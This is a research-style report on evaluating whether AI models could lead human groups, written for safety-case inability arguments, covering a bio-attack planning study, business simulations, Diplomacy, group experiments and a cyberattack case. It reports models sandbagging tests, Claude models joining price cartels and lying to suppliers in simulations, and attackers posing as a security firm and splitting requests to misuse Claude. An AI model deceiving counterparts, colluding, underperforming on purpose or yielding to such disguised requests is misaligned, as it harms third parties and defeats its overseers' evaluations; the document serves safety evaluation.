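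By the same calculation, if the developer wanted the second chain to have at most a 0.02 chance of success and could change nothing else, the chance of holding the group together would have to be 0.1 or less. A leadership test would therefore have to provide good evidence that the model fails at least nine times in ten, even with strong elicitation, and a disappointing score alone would not be enough. For extreme harms, the real chances are probably much lower than in the example because, as Shevlane and colleagues note, even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail.

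Multiplying the four numbers assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at the next. This may be wrong for recruiting and holding the group together, because both depend on the people involved. Suppose that half of all situations are favourable, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of these two steps, and the other half are unfavourable, with a 0.1 chance of recruiting the group and a 0.3 chance of holding it together. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the chance of succeeding at both steps rises from 0.30 to 0.42, and the chance for the whole project rises from 0.12 to about 0.17. If the people who are easiest to recruit are also the quickest to leave, the correlation is negative. Swapping the two chances of holding the group together, 0.9 and 0.3, lowers the chance for the whole project to about 0.07.

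A chain cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, and this is the only firm upper limit without an assumption about how the steps are correlated. The limit is 0.02 for the model alone and 0.5 for the model with a specialist. A developer can therefore conclude from a very low technical score that the chain is unlikely to succeed, whatever the correlation, but only if the model has to do the technical step itself.

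Zhu's correlations compare different models, so they might let a developer estimate an untested factor from a model's other scores. They do not measure whether a given model tends to succeed at recruiting people and at keeping them in the same projects. Only repeated trials with whole groups would show whether those successes occur together.

### A result that would settle the question

Zhu proposes two checks for claims that a new benchmark measures something distinct. The first is to adjust all scores for release date and see whether the new benchmark still separates from the general factor. The second is to test whether several factors drawn from the existing benchmarks predict the new scores better than a single average does. A benchmark adds a new skill to the set if it passes both checks, and measures general progress again if it passes neither.

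For a skill that no existing benchmark covers, Zhu adds, these checks are not enough and the test needs an outside standard of success. For leadership, the natural standard is how well real groups perform. Researchers could take a few dozen models released around the same time, measure their persuasion, long independent work and reasoning, and then assign each one at random to lead many groups. They would also vary the position by giving some of the leaders a budget or the power to assign work and withholding it from others. A simple model of the results would be

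*L* = *a* + *b·C* + *u* + *v* + *e*.

Here *L* is the group's result, *a* is a constant, *C* is the leading model's component scores, and *b* is the set of weights that best fit the data. The term *u* is whatever else about the model consistently helps or hurts its groups, *v* is the effect of the position, and *e* is chance. If the component scores predict the results of models left out of the analysis and *u* is close to zero, the existing tests suffice. If *u* is large and reappears with new groups and new tasks, leadership is a separate skill. If *v* is much larger than the differences between models, position matters most. The answer could easily be a mixture, in which case the sizes of the terms would show how much each kind of test contributes.

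This experiment would have to be large, because Zhu's 96 configurations were few for finding a separate factor and each leader here would need many groups. Much smaller trials could still provide important evidence for a safety case. If even one model failed a component test but led groups well, that component would not be necessary for leading, and developers could not cite failure on it as proof that a model cannot lead. If a model passed every component test but its groups still did badly under strong elicitation and in several positions, its developer would have evidence of inability that the component tests could not provide. Until someone runs such trials, a developer who cites a model's technical failure in a safety case should also test whether the model can recruit a person with the missing skill and keep that person working.

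## Testing the quality of plans

Choosing a plan is the easiest of a leader's five functions to test on its own, because a model can do it without followers. An evaluator can ask experts to grade the model's written plan, have the model run a simulated business, or have it play a strategy game against people. The same model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a developer who claims that a model cannot plan should say which kind of test it failed.

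### Written plans graded by experts

Experts can grade a plan that would be too dangerous to carry out. RAND, an American research organization, tried this with two language models from the summer of 2023. It asked teams of researchers to play groups planning a biological attack, and compared the plans of teams that could use a model with those of teams that could not (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*).

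The twelve main teams had three members each, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and model A, and a third had the internet and model B. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a detailed plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless and achievable). The biologists judged biological feasibility, *B*, and the security experts judged operational feasibility, *O*. Mouton and colleagues combined the two into a viability score, the geometric mean:

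*V* = √(*B* × *O*).

This formula penalizes a plan that is strong in one area and weak in the other. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The ordinary average of those scores is about 2.9, but the plan's viability score was 2.37.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the "satisfactory" band, which begins at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning such an attack.

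The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect, calculated from the published scores, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Given how much the scores varied, a study would need about 50 teams with a model and 50 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain. At RAND's limit of 80 hours per person, those teams would work up to 24,000 hours in total, not counting grading.

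Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, questions whether statistical significance is the right standard for this study and a similar one by OpenAI. He notes that OpenAI's result would have been statistically significant without a correction that the researchers applied. Whether or not a result is significant, an inability argument requires the developer to decide before the trial how large a gain would be dangerous, and then show that the results rule out a gain that large. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models were from the knowledge an attack would need, so their study cannot establish a margin of safety.

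Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or language models, scored only 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's restrictions, had the highest score, 5.24. The researchers credit that team's own reading, not the model. Its score may be too high, because only four experts graded the plan and it did not go through the formal group discussion. That discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the gap between teams with and without a model.

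Teams with model A equalled or beat the internet-only team on operational feasibility in all four scenarios, although they did worse on biology in three. Teams with model B showed no such advantage. This pattern could easily be luck, because there was only one team for each combination of model and scenario. But the combined score hides it, so evaluators who want to measure planning should report the operational score separately.

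Two features of the design also gave the models little chance to show that they could plan. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its results partly reflect its willingness to answer. To argue that the model is unable to plan, the developer would have to repeat the trial with a version trained not to refuse. The suggested team makeup also included a human strategist on each team, so a model that was good at strategy might have had little to add. A developer who wants to test the model's own planning could compare three groups: people alone, people with the model, and the model alone. Without the people working alone as a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 4 reflects a poor planner or a hard task.

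Experts should grade the plans blind, without knowing who or what wrote each one. Removing names may not be enough, since graders can recognize a model by its style, and fluent prose can make a weak plan look better. An editor could put all the plans into one format before grading. The evaluator could also include a few plans with known flaws to check that the graders notice them.

Even good graders can approve a plan that would fail. Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. Every step looks reasonable, but the whole plan would work only about 36% of the time. A good leader would notice when a step had failed and change the plan, but graders can't tell from a document written in advance whether the planner would do this. Mouton and colleagues say that they graded only the planning phase and that carrying out the work would probably be harder.

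Newer models may also recognize a test and deliberately do worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The problem is serious for written plans because a deliberately mediocre plan looks much like a mediocre plan from a model doing its best. When a company reports a planning trial in a *system card*, the safety document that accompanies a new model, reviewers should look for the number of teams, the human baseline, the blinding, and some evidence that the model was trying.

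### Simulated businesses

In a simulation, the model has to deal with the results of its plan. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put AI agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but performance often got worse over a long run. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some then got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

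The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Its score is its bank balance at the end. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs, which also has AI systems run real shops, added problems it had met with real vending machines, including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

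*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The runs that ended in confusion in early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 perform. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that, though ordinary people might also earn much less than the estimate.

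These tests are cheap compared with an expert trial. One simulated year costs about $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so an evaluator can afford to do many runs and test several versions of the scaffolding.

A model may end with a low balance because it turned down profitable but dishonest moves, not because it planned poorly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price-fixing less often than earlier Claude models and made less money. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in the competitive Vending-Bench Arena. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, though it still misled suppliers. An honest model can still score highly, as Astra did without telling any lies that Andon Labs could find. But someone misusing a model could train it to make dishonest moves, so a developer making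 an inability argument should read the logs to check whether the model failed to find a profitable move or declined to make it.

High scores can mislead too. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticizes Vending-Bench for this weakness, because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that nobody would believe.

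Their own simulation relies almost entirely on fixed rules. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company that starts with $1 million and no customers, for 500 days. It uses 34 tools and a business database to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. Customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they will accept at that price. The agent cannot see those minimums and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints, while competitors raise customers' expectations and the economy changes. Many decisions cost money immediately and pay off weeks later, if at all.

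Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. Someone who needs a dependable manager would be right to reject it, but a safety reviewer can't dismiss its successful run, because an attacker who can start over may need only one success.

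Four of the models also appear among the top ten on Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2: average balance (start: $500) | CEO-Bench: best final cash (start: $1 million) | CEO-Bench: bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 | 2 |

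Claude Opus 4.7 multiplied its money more than twentyfold with the vending machine but lost 93% of its money in its best run at the software company. A developer who cited only the second result could make the model look incapable of running a business. The model's successor, Opus 4.8, did worse with the vending machine but much better with the company.

A simple set of rules beat every model in CEO-Bench. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use, and it finished with $15.8 million. The comparison favored the rules, because Chen and colleagues found them by searching through many versions in the simulator, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. Nobody planning a real campaign can rehearse it that way, so a fairer baseline for a safety case would be people who get the same single attempt.

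*CEO Arena*, a benchmark from September 2026, had less one-sided results. Eight models run companies that compete with one another and with a fixed policy chosen after a search across 75 simulated worlds. Over 24 runs the policy never went bankrupt, but it finished behind three of the eight models. The design is also more robust than that of CEO-Bench, which used one random seed and ranked models by their best run. *CEO Arena* averages results over three random versions of the market and changes the mix of competitors.

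Scaffolding also makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the team's own minimal software to Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built mainly for programming, both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. A developer that tested only with its standard product could mistake a poor setup for an inability to plan. Earlier, two open-source programs had failed to manage context reliably over 500 days, so the team cleared each agent's history every simulated week and kept only a memory file that the agent could edit.

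The final balance shows little about why a run failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation with several sites, makes the same point about business benchmarks in general. Chen and colleagues looked for causes by checking how much of its advertising money each agent spent on the channel that worked best, comparing its cash forecasts with its real balance four weeks later, and counting how often it used the word "if" in its notes. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better on all three measures than the weaker models. Counting "if" is a crude measure of planning, because a model can list contingencies and never act on them. The forecasts are more useful, because an agent that cannot predict its cash four weeks ahead has little basis for a 500-day plan.

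Chen and colleagues tried shortening the simulation to 50 days, but none of the models they ran this way finished with more than its starting cash. They take this as a sign that models struggle even with short-term goals, though a company with no customers may have little chance of recovering its costs in 50 days. Removing the competitor made the task significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seems to have had more trouble with a shifting market than with running a company as such. Evaluators can locate a weakness the same way, by changing one source of difficulty at a time and seeing which change helps.

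A different benchmark, also called CEO-Bench, comes closer to testing how well a model leads a group. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a model has to reallocate a company's resources while four advisers with different roles give it conflicting advice. The five models tested had little trouble producing valid plans. Those that engaged more deeply with the disagreement tended to choose more cautious, moderate actions. This could be a weakness when a company needs a sharp change of direction, but caution may also be the right response to mixed advice. Some models stuck to their earlier course, which helped in ambiguous situations and hurt when circumstances had reversed. If an evaluator used only one kind of scenario, a model with this habit could do well or badly depending on which kind it was.

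Even this exercise leaves out most of what a leader does. The advisers give their views without being asked, and the leader doesn't have to keep anyone working. In the first CEO-Bench, equations determine how customers behave, and the company's research gets done once the agent pays for it. Failure on that test is evidence of poor planning under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether people would follow the agent.

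### Strategy games against people

Human opponents notice a plan and try to defeat it, which few simulated customers do. The usual test of planning against such opponents is *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. A player needs allies to do well and has to judge when an ally will betray them.

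In 2022, Meta entered a system called Cicero in an anonymous online league. It played 40 games and ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one. A language model wrote Cicero's messages and a separate planning engine chose its moves, so its success could have come from good moves, persuasive messages, or both.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero won most games, but it seems to have done so mainly by strategy. Its messages did not always match its moves, and people were still better at using talk to persuade, deceive and negotiate.

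Cicero's results are useful evidence that a system can outplay people by choosing good moves while remaining worse than they are at winning others over. A strong result in such a game therefore does not show that the system could hold a group together. Testing Cicero's language model alone would also have missed most of the system's strategic ability. If a suitable planning engine exists, a developer should assume that an attacker might connect one to the model. Such engines seldom exist outside games, since real campaigns have no complete list of legal moves.

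Such tests mainly require people's time. With one AI player in each game, 40 games of *Diplomacy* have 240 places for human players, each of whom may spend hours negotiating. Models can play one another instead, which requires no human players. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in the Vending-Bench Arena. Four games is a small sample, and a ranking among models does not show how well any of them would do against a person. Models may even win through a skill that would not work against people, such as guessing how another language model will respond.

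Game results can overstate or understate how well a model plans. Games have fixed rules and an agreed way to win, so a model may do better in them than in a real campaign, where even the goal can be in dispute. But a general-purpose model may lose because it misreads the board, and still give sound advice to people who can read it. Evaluators should check that the model can follow the rules and track the position before treating a loss as evidence of poor planning.

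### Strategic decisions in a real campaign

Cases of misuse show what people have used models to do when no test designer chose the task. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest public example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity that turned out to be attackers using its model Claude to try to break into other organizations' systems. It later attributed the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

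In a cyberattack that Anthropic disrupted, human operators chose the targets and made the main strategic decisions, while Claude did most of the work. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, against about 30 targets. A summary on Daniel Christian's website describes the operators' remaining role as little more than "strategic approval", and Anthropic's full report has a heading that refers to autonomous operations "with human supervision".

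The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, but choosing the targets may be very little of the work and still determine most of the strategy. "Approval" could also mean either that a person agreed to a step Claude proposed, in which case Claude did some of the planning, or that Claude carried out a step the person had already decided on. The difference matters for a safety case because only the first would show that the model can plan a campaign.

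The way the attackers got Claude to cooperate may also have kept it from planning. They posed as a security company running authorized tests and split the operation into small requests that looked harmless. A model that is shown only pieces of a project and given a false description of it cannot easily choose the project's overall direction. The operators also had a strategy already and may not have wanted one from Claude. So Claude's limited strategic role is weak evidence that it could not have done more.

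The account also has limits, because Anthropic makes the model and could observe how the group used Claude but not what its members discussed among themselves. Anthropic published a further report on misuse in September 2026, and its entry in Malpedia, a public library of information on malicious software, lists 37 numbered threat groups. With that many cases, investigators could look for a shift of strategic work from people to models, but they would have to record who first proposed the targets in each case and who changed the plan when something went wrong.

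## Measuring what a leader adds to a group of people

An evaluator needs a group to test a leader's other four functions, from assigning roles to keeping people committed. But the group's results also depend on its members' abilities and on luck. Economists faced the same difficulty when measuring how much managers add to a firm's output, as in *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) and *Managers and productivity in retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023). In a firm, the best managers may also get the best staff. Researchers in a laboratory can prevent this by assigning leaders to groups at random.

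### Repeated random assignment

Before the group work, each participant takes tests of the individual skills the task needs. The researchers then assign each leader at random to several groups, with new followers each time. They use the skill scores to predict each group's score and compare the prediction with the actual result. If a leader's groups consistently score higher than predicted, the leader is probably adding something the skill tests did not measure.

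Weidmann and colleagues used this method, and a slightly simplified version of their model is

*G* = *m* + *c·X* + *a* + *e*.

Here *G* is one group's score and *m* is the average score of all groups. *X* is the leader's own task skill, measured as a distance from the average, and *c* is the weight that best fits the data. The term *a*, which stays the same from group to group, is what the leader adds beyond that skill. The term *e* covers everything particular to one group, such as able followers or a lucky guess.

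To estimate *a*, researchers subtract the predicted score, *m* + *c·X*, from each group's actual score and average the differences. Suppose a leader's six groups are each predicted to score 60, and they score 71, 58, 69, 74, 63 and 67. They average 67, so the estimate of *a* is 7 points, even though one group scored below its prediction.

Each leader's estimate is an average over only six groups, so some luck remains, and the estimates vary more than the leaders' real contributions do. Weidmann and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between leaders from chance differences between groups. They express the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the groups' scores spread. A leader effect of 0.5 SD means replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation above average raises a group's score by half a standard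 deviation.

### People leading people and AI agents

In the experiment, each of 249 people led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with people and the rest with agents, and they switched a day or two later.

The groups solved hidden profile puzzles, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. Each question had five possible answers. Every member, including the leader, received eight clues, half of them private. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were distractions. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, keep track of time and decide how likely each answer was. To measure the leaders' own skills, the researchers had them type for a minute, take an intelligence test and solve three similar puzzles alone with all the clues.

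The leader effect was about 0.65 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.55 SD after accounting for the leaders' own skills. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Leadership Skills* (2025), shows slightly lower adjusted values of about 0.52 for AI followers and 0.46 for human ones. Leaders one SD above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one SD below solved 10%.

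Weidmann and colleagues also report that the leader's identity alone explains 50% of the variation in scores with human followers and 57% with AI followers. These percentages are somewhat too high because, with six groups per leader, luck would make identity seem to explain about 17% of the variation even if all leaders were equally good. A fairer estimate is about 42%, the square of 0.65.

The best leaders tended to score well on tests of intelligence, reading emotions in faces and assigning workers to tasks. Gender, age, ethnicity and education did not predict who led well. People who were more willing to lead also tended to overrate their own performance, so an evaluator who needs human leaders for comparison should choose them at random instead of asking for volunteers.

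### How well AI agents stand in for followers

People who led human groups well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81, or 0.69 after accounting for the leaders' own skills. Both figures are corrected for measurement error; the uncorrected figures are 0.67 and 0.52. An evaluator could get closer to the corrected figures by having a model lead hundreds of simulated groups, which would average out most of the luck in its scores with those groups.

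Even if the corrected correlations are right, a person who leads AI followers poorly may lead people well. Suppose a person's true score with AI followers is one standard deviation below average. If scores follow a normal curve, this person has about a one-in-twelve chance of being better than average at leading people when the correlation is 0.81, and about a one-in-six chance when it is 0.69. A poor result with simulated followers is therefore a reason to expect a poor result with people, but a safety case about a serious harm would need stronger evidence.

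Emotion seems to matter less with AI followers. Leaders who wrote in a more positive tone had more successful human groups, but with AI agents the link was about half as strong and could have been due to chance. Skill at reading emotions was also slightly less correlated with success in the AI test (0.37, compared with 0.45), though this difference could also be due to chance. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered the information and sometimes suggested ways to solve the puzzle. Weidmann and colleagues did not try to make their agents as varied as real people.

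The simulated version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human one, and ran without supervision, which makes it attractive for testing many models. But all 249 leaders were human, so the correlations may not hold when the leader is an AI system. A model might do well with simulated followers for reasons that don't carry over to people. For example, it might send long, dense messages that another model can take in at once but that a person with a few minutes left may skim.

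### Studies that put AI systems in charge of people

The natural next experiment is to have a model and a sample of human leaders each direct several randomly assigned groups of people. No published study seems to have done this in full. Apart from the experiment by Zohrehvand and colleagues, most laboratory studies give the AI system a narrower job than managing a team, such as guiding a discussion or judging people's work.

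*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between a model and human leaders. In the study, 281 groups of five people had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but the full set of facts favoured Eldoron. Some groups had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, who was instructed to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups saw only a short message encouraging them to share what they knew, or had no help.

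| Help for the group | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. One reason may be that 68% of GPT-4o's messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Groups seem to have given more weight to what they heard about Myloria than about Eldoron.

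These results are weak evidence that GPT-4o could not lead. A rough 95% interval for its effect on the decision, compared with a human facilitator, runs from 22 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The facilitators also had no clues and no authority to decide. In the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, the leader made the final decision, so a model in that role could have used the facts its followers gave it.

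*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. When someone sent a message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. It stepped in only when one of these options scored above 70 out of 100. All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help (32.6%), compared with 26 of the 46 groups where GPT-5 wrote to the whole group and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately (56.5% in both cases).

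GPT-5 may have produced part of this gain by getting people to agree. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. The GPT-5 groups that received private messages did not share significantly more private information about the right candidate than groups without help. Bringing a group to agreement is part of leading it, but an evaluator should also count how often the group agrees on a wrong answer.

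The better result cannot be credited to the newer model alone. Córdova and colleagues used smaller groups and timed GPT-5's messages to suit the conversation, whereas GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Their puzzle may also have been easier, because group members did not all start out favouring the same wrong answer. They had no human facilitators, so their results cannot be used to compare GPT-5 with a person.

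An earlier study, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), compared a human leader with a model, but the followers were AI agents. A small team of GPT-4 agents finished its task faster when a person replaced GPT-4 as leader. The researchers ran the human-led version only three times, compared with 20 for the others.

### Why followers' ratings are a poor measure

Followers' ratings of their leader can depend on things that have little to do with leadership, though they are easier to collect than measurements of what the group achieves. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 people into teams of three and told them that a human or AI manager would pick the best player for a bonus. The choice was actually random, but winners rated their manager as more competent, fair and trustworthy than losers did.

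*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two further experiments in which winners were chosen at random. In one, 1,157 participants read a short description that presented the AI manager as either competent or hesitant. Winning affected their ratings of its leadership much more than the description did. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, ratings also differed from results, as people preferred the facilitator that wrote to the whole group although private messages worked equally well.

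People can also respond differently to a leader labelled as an AI. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged algorithmic authority less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than human authority. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people worked in a virtual workplace built in the video game Minecraft. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but by contrast with the first experiment, this did not harm workers' motivation or sense of fairness. This is some evidence that people will keep working for an AI system, but the experiment concerned pay and evaluation, so it provides little evidence about whether the system can coordinate a team.

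Reports from small workplace trials are inconclusive. According to the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, an AI manager got employees to plan their day in advance 44% of the time, compared with 45% for a human manager. HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication, gives figures of 74% and 60% for what appears to be the same trial.

### Comparing a model with human leaders

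A direct test would assign followers at random to a model or to one of a sample of human leaders, and give every leader the same puzzles, time limit and power to decide. Followers might react to being told that their leader is an AI system, whatever the quality of its leadership. The evaluator should therefore vary what they know, for example by telling half of them who is leading them and the rest only that it may be a person or an AI system. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which telling employees that their feedback came from AI offset the value of using it. Performance without disclosure matters in practice because someone misusing a model might hide what it is.

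Accounting for the leader's own skills is harder when the leader is a model. A model writes faster than any person and may solve every puzzle it tries alone, so a prediction based on human leaders would have to extrapolate far beyond the data. The evaluator should therefore report both the model's total effect on its groups and the adjusted effect. The adjusted effect shows whether leadership is a separate skill. The total effect matters more for an inability argument, because an attacker would not care whether a group succeeded through good questions or the model's quick reasoning.

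The number of groups depends on the size of the gap that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose that groups led by the model really score 0.5 SD lower than groups led by an average person. The number of teams needed in each arm (one arm for the model and one for human leaders) is approximately

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*².

Here *d* is the gap, 0.5. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The answer is 2 × 2.487² / 0.25, or about 50 teams per arm.

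The table shows how quickly this number grows as the gap shrinks. It assumes three followers per team and a different human leader for every team in the human arm. The last column uses the total leader effect of 0.65 SD and assumes that leaders' abilities follow a normal curve.

| True gap | Teams per arm | People needed | Human leaders who are worse than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 SD | 13 | 91 | 6% |
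| 0.5 SD | 50 | 350 | 22% |
| 0.3 SD | 138 | 966 | 32% |
| 0.2 SD | 310 | 2,170 | 38% |

A model that is 0.5 SD worse than the average human leader would still be better than about one in five human leaders. Real groups often manage with a leader from the bottom fifth, so a developer who truthfully says that the model leads worse than most people has not shown that it cannot lead. Comparing the model's groups with groups that have no leader would give better evidence. If the model really adds nothing, a study needs about 310 teams per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.2 SD.

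The calculation also requires the groups to be independent. If eight people led six groups each, those 48 groups would provide only about as much information about the average human leader as 15 groups with different leaders, because a few unusually good or bad leaders could shift the average. Having each person lead several groups is useful for finding out who leads well, but a comparison between a model and people in general works better with many human leaders who each lead one group.

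Such a trial can be inexpensive. Alsobay and colleagues paid each participant $3.75, which comes to about $1,300 for 350 people, before recruitment fees.

### Longer tasks that would test more of the job

A short cooperative puzzle leaves out much of what makes leadership difficult. The researchers recruit the followers, so the leader does not have to. The followers also share the same goal and do not have to stay loyal for months.

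Studies usually exclude groups that lose a member. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups, 42 of them because at least one person did not cast a final vote. Alsobay and colleagues excluded 36 of 317. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people discuss a problem, but in a leadership test they would hide the failure of a leader who drives people away. A leadership test should keep such groups and score them on what they finish.

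Groups could transcribe old letters for a local archive, which is a harmless way to test more of the job. Each group might have six followers who work two hours a week for eight weeks. The work is useful, and graders can check its accuracy without knowing who led the group. A leader also has plenty to organize, because some letters are harder to read than others and a volunteer who knows the town's history may recognize a name that puzzles everyone else.

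To test recruiting, researchers could give each leader the same budget and a random list of 40 people who have agreed to receive invitations. The score would be the number who attend the first session rather than the number who accept, since accepting is easy. Chan and Prometti (2025), in *AI as Manager and Job Preferences*, registered a field experiment in which people evaluate job offers that differ in pay, flexibility and type of manager. Similar offers could show whether people avoid working for an AI system even when its invitations are well written.

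Evaluators can partly test how well a leader assigns roles without carrying out the assignments. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people and language models act as managers who decide whether a human or an AI worker should do each project. They have information on which worker is likely to be more accurate and how much the human would enjoy the project. With the archive, evaluators could also see what happens after such a choice, for example whether a volunteer who always gets the dull letters stops coming.

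Loyalty is easier to measure when people have a reason to leave. In the fourth week, researchers could offer a random half of the followers a place in another study that pays more, and vary the raise. If one leader's followers leave for an extra dollar an hour and another's stay when offered five dollars more, the second leader has probably earned more commitment. Eight weeks is still short, so some groups should continue for six months with fewer hours a week.

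Researchers could create a mild conflict by promising some followers a small bonus if the group keeps the original spelling and others a bonus if the group modernizes it. The leader would have to settle the question, and the researchers would measure how much work each side did afterwards.

Researchers could also pay one randomly chosen follower in each group to leave in the fifth week, without warning the leader, and record how long the group takes to return to its earlier pace. The choice should be random because when people leave on their own, a bad leader may lose the best ones first, and it would be hard to tell whether a slow recovery was due to the leader or to the weaker team.

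Participants should know in advance that their leader may be an AI system and that researchers may change pay or membership during the project. They should be free to leave at any time and keep the money they have earned. A human supervisor should be able to stop a leader who bullies or misleads them.

The main obstacle is cost. With 50 teams per arm, the followers would work up to 9,600 hours. At $14.40 an hour, the median rate that Alsobay and colleagues paid, this would cost up to about $138,000, not including the human leaders' pay. AI followers, which developers will be tempted to use instead, are least convincing at the behavior that the longer task adds. An AI agent does not get tired of old letters or need a better-paid job. An evaluator could instruct it to quit after being ignored three times, but the result would then depend heavily on that rule.

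## What teams of AI agents show about leadership

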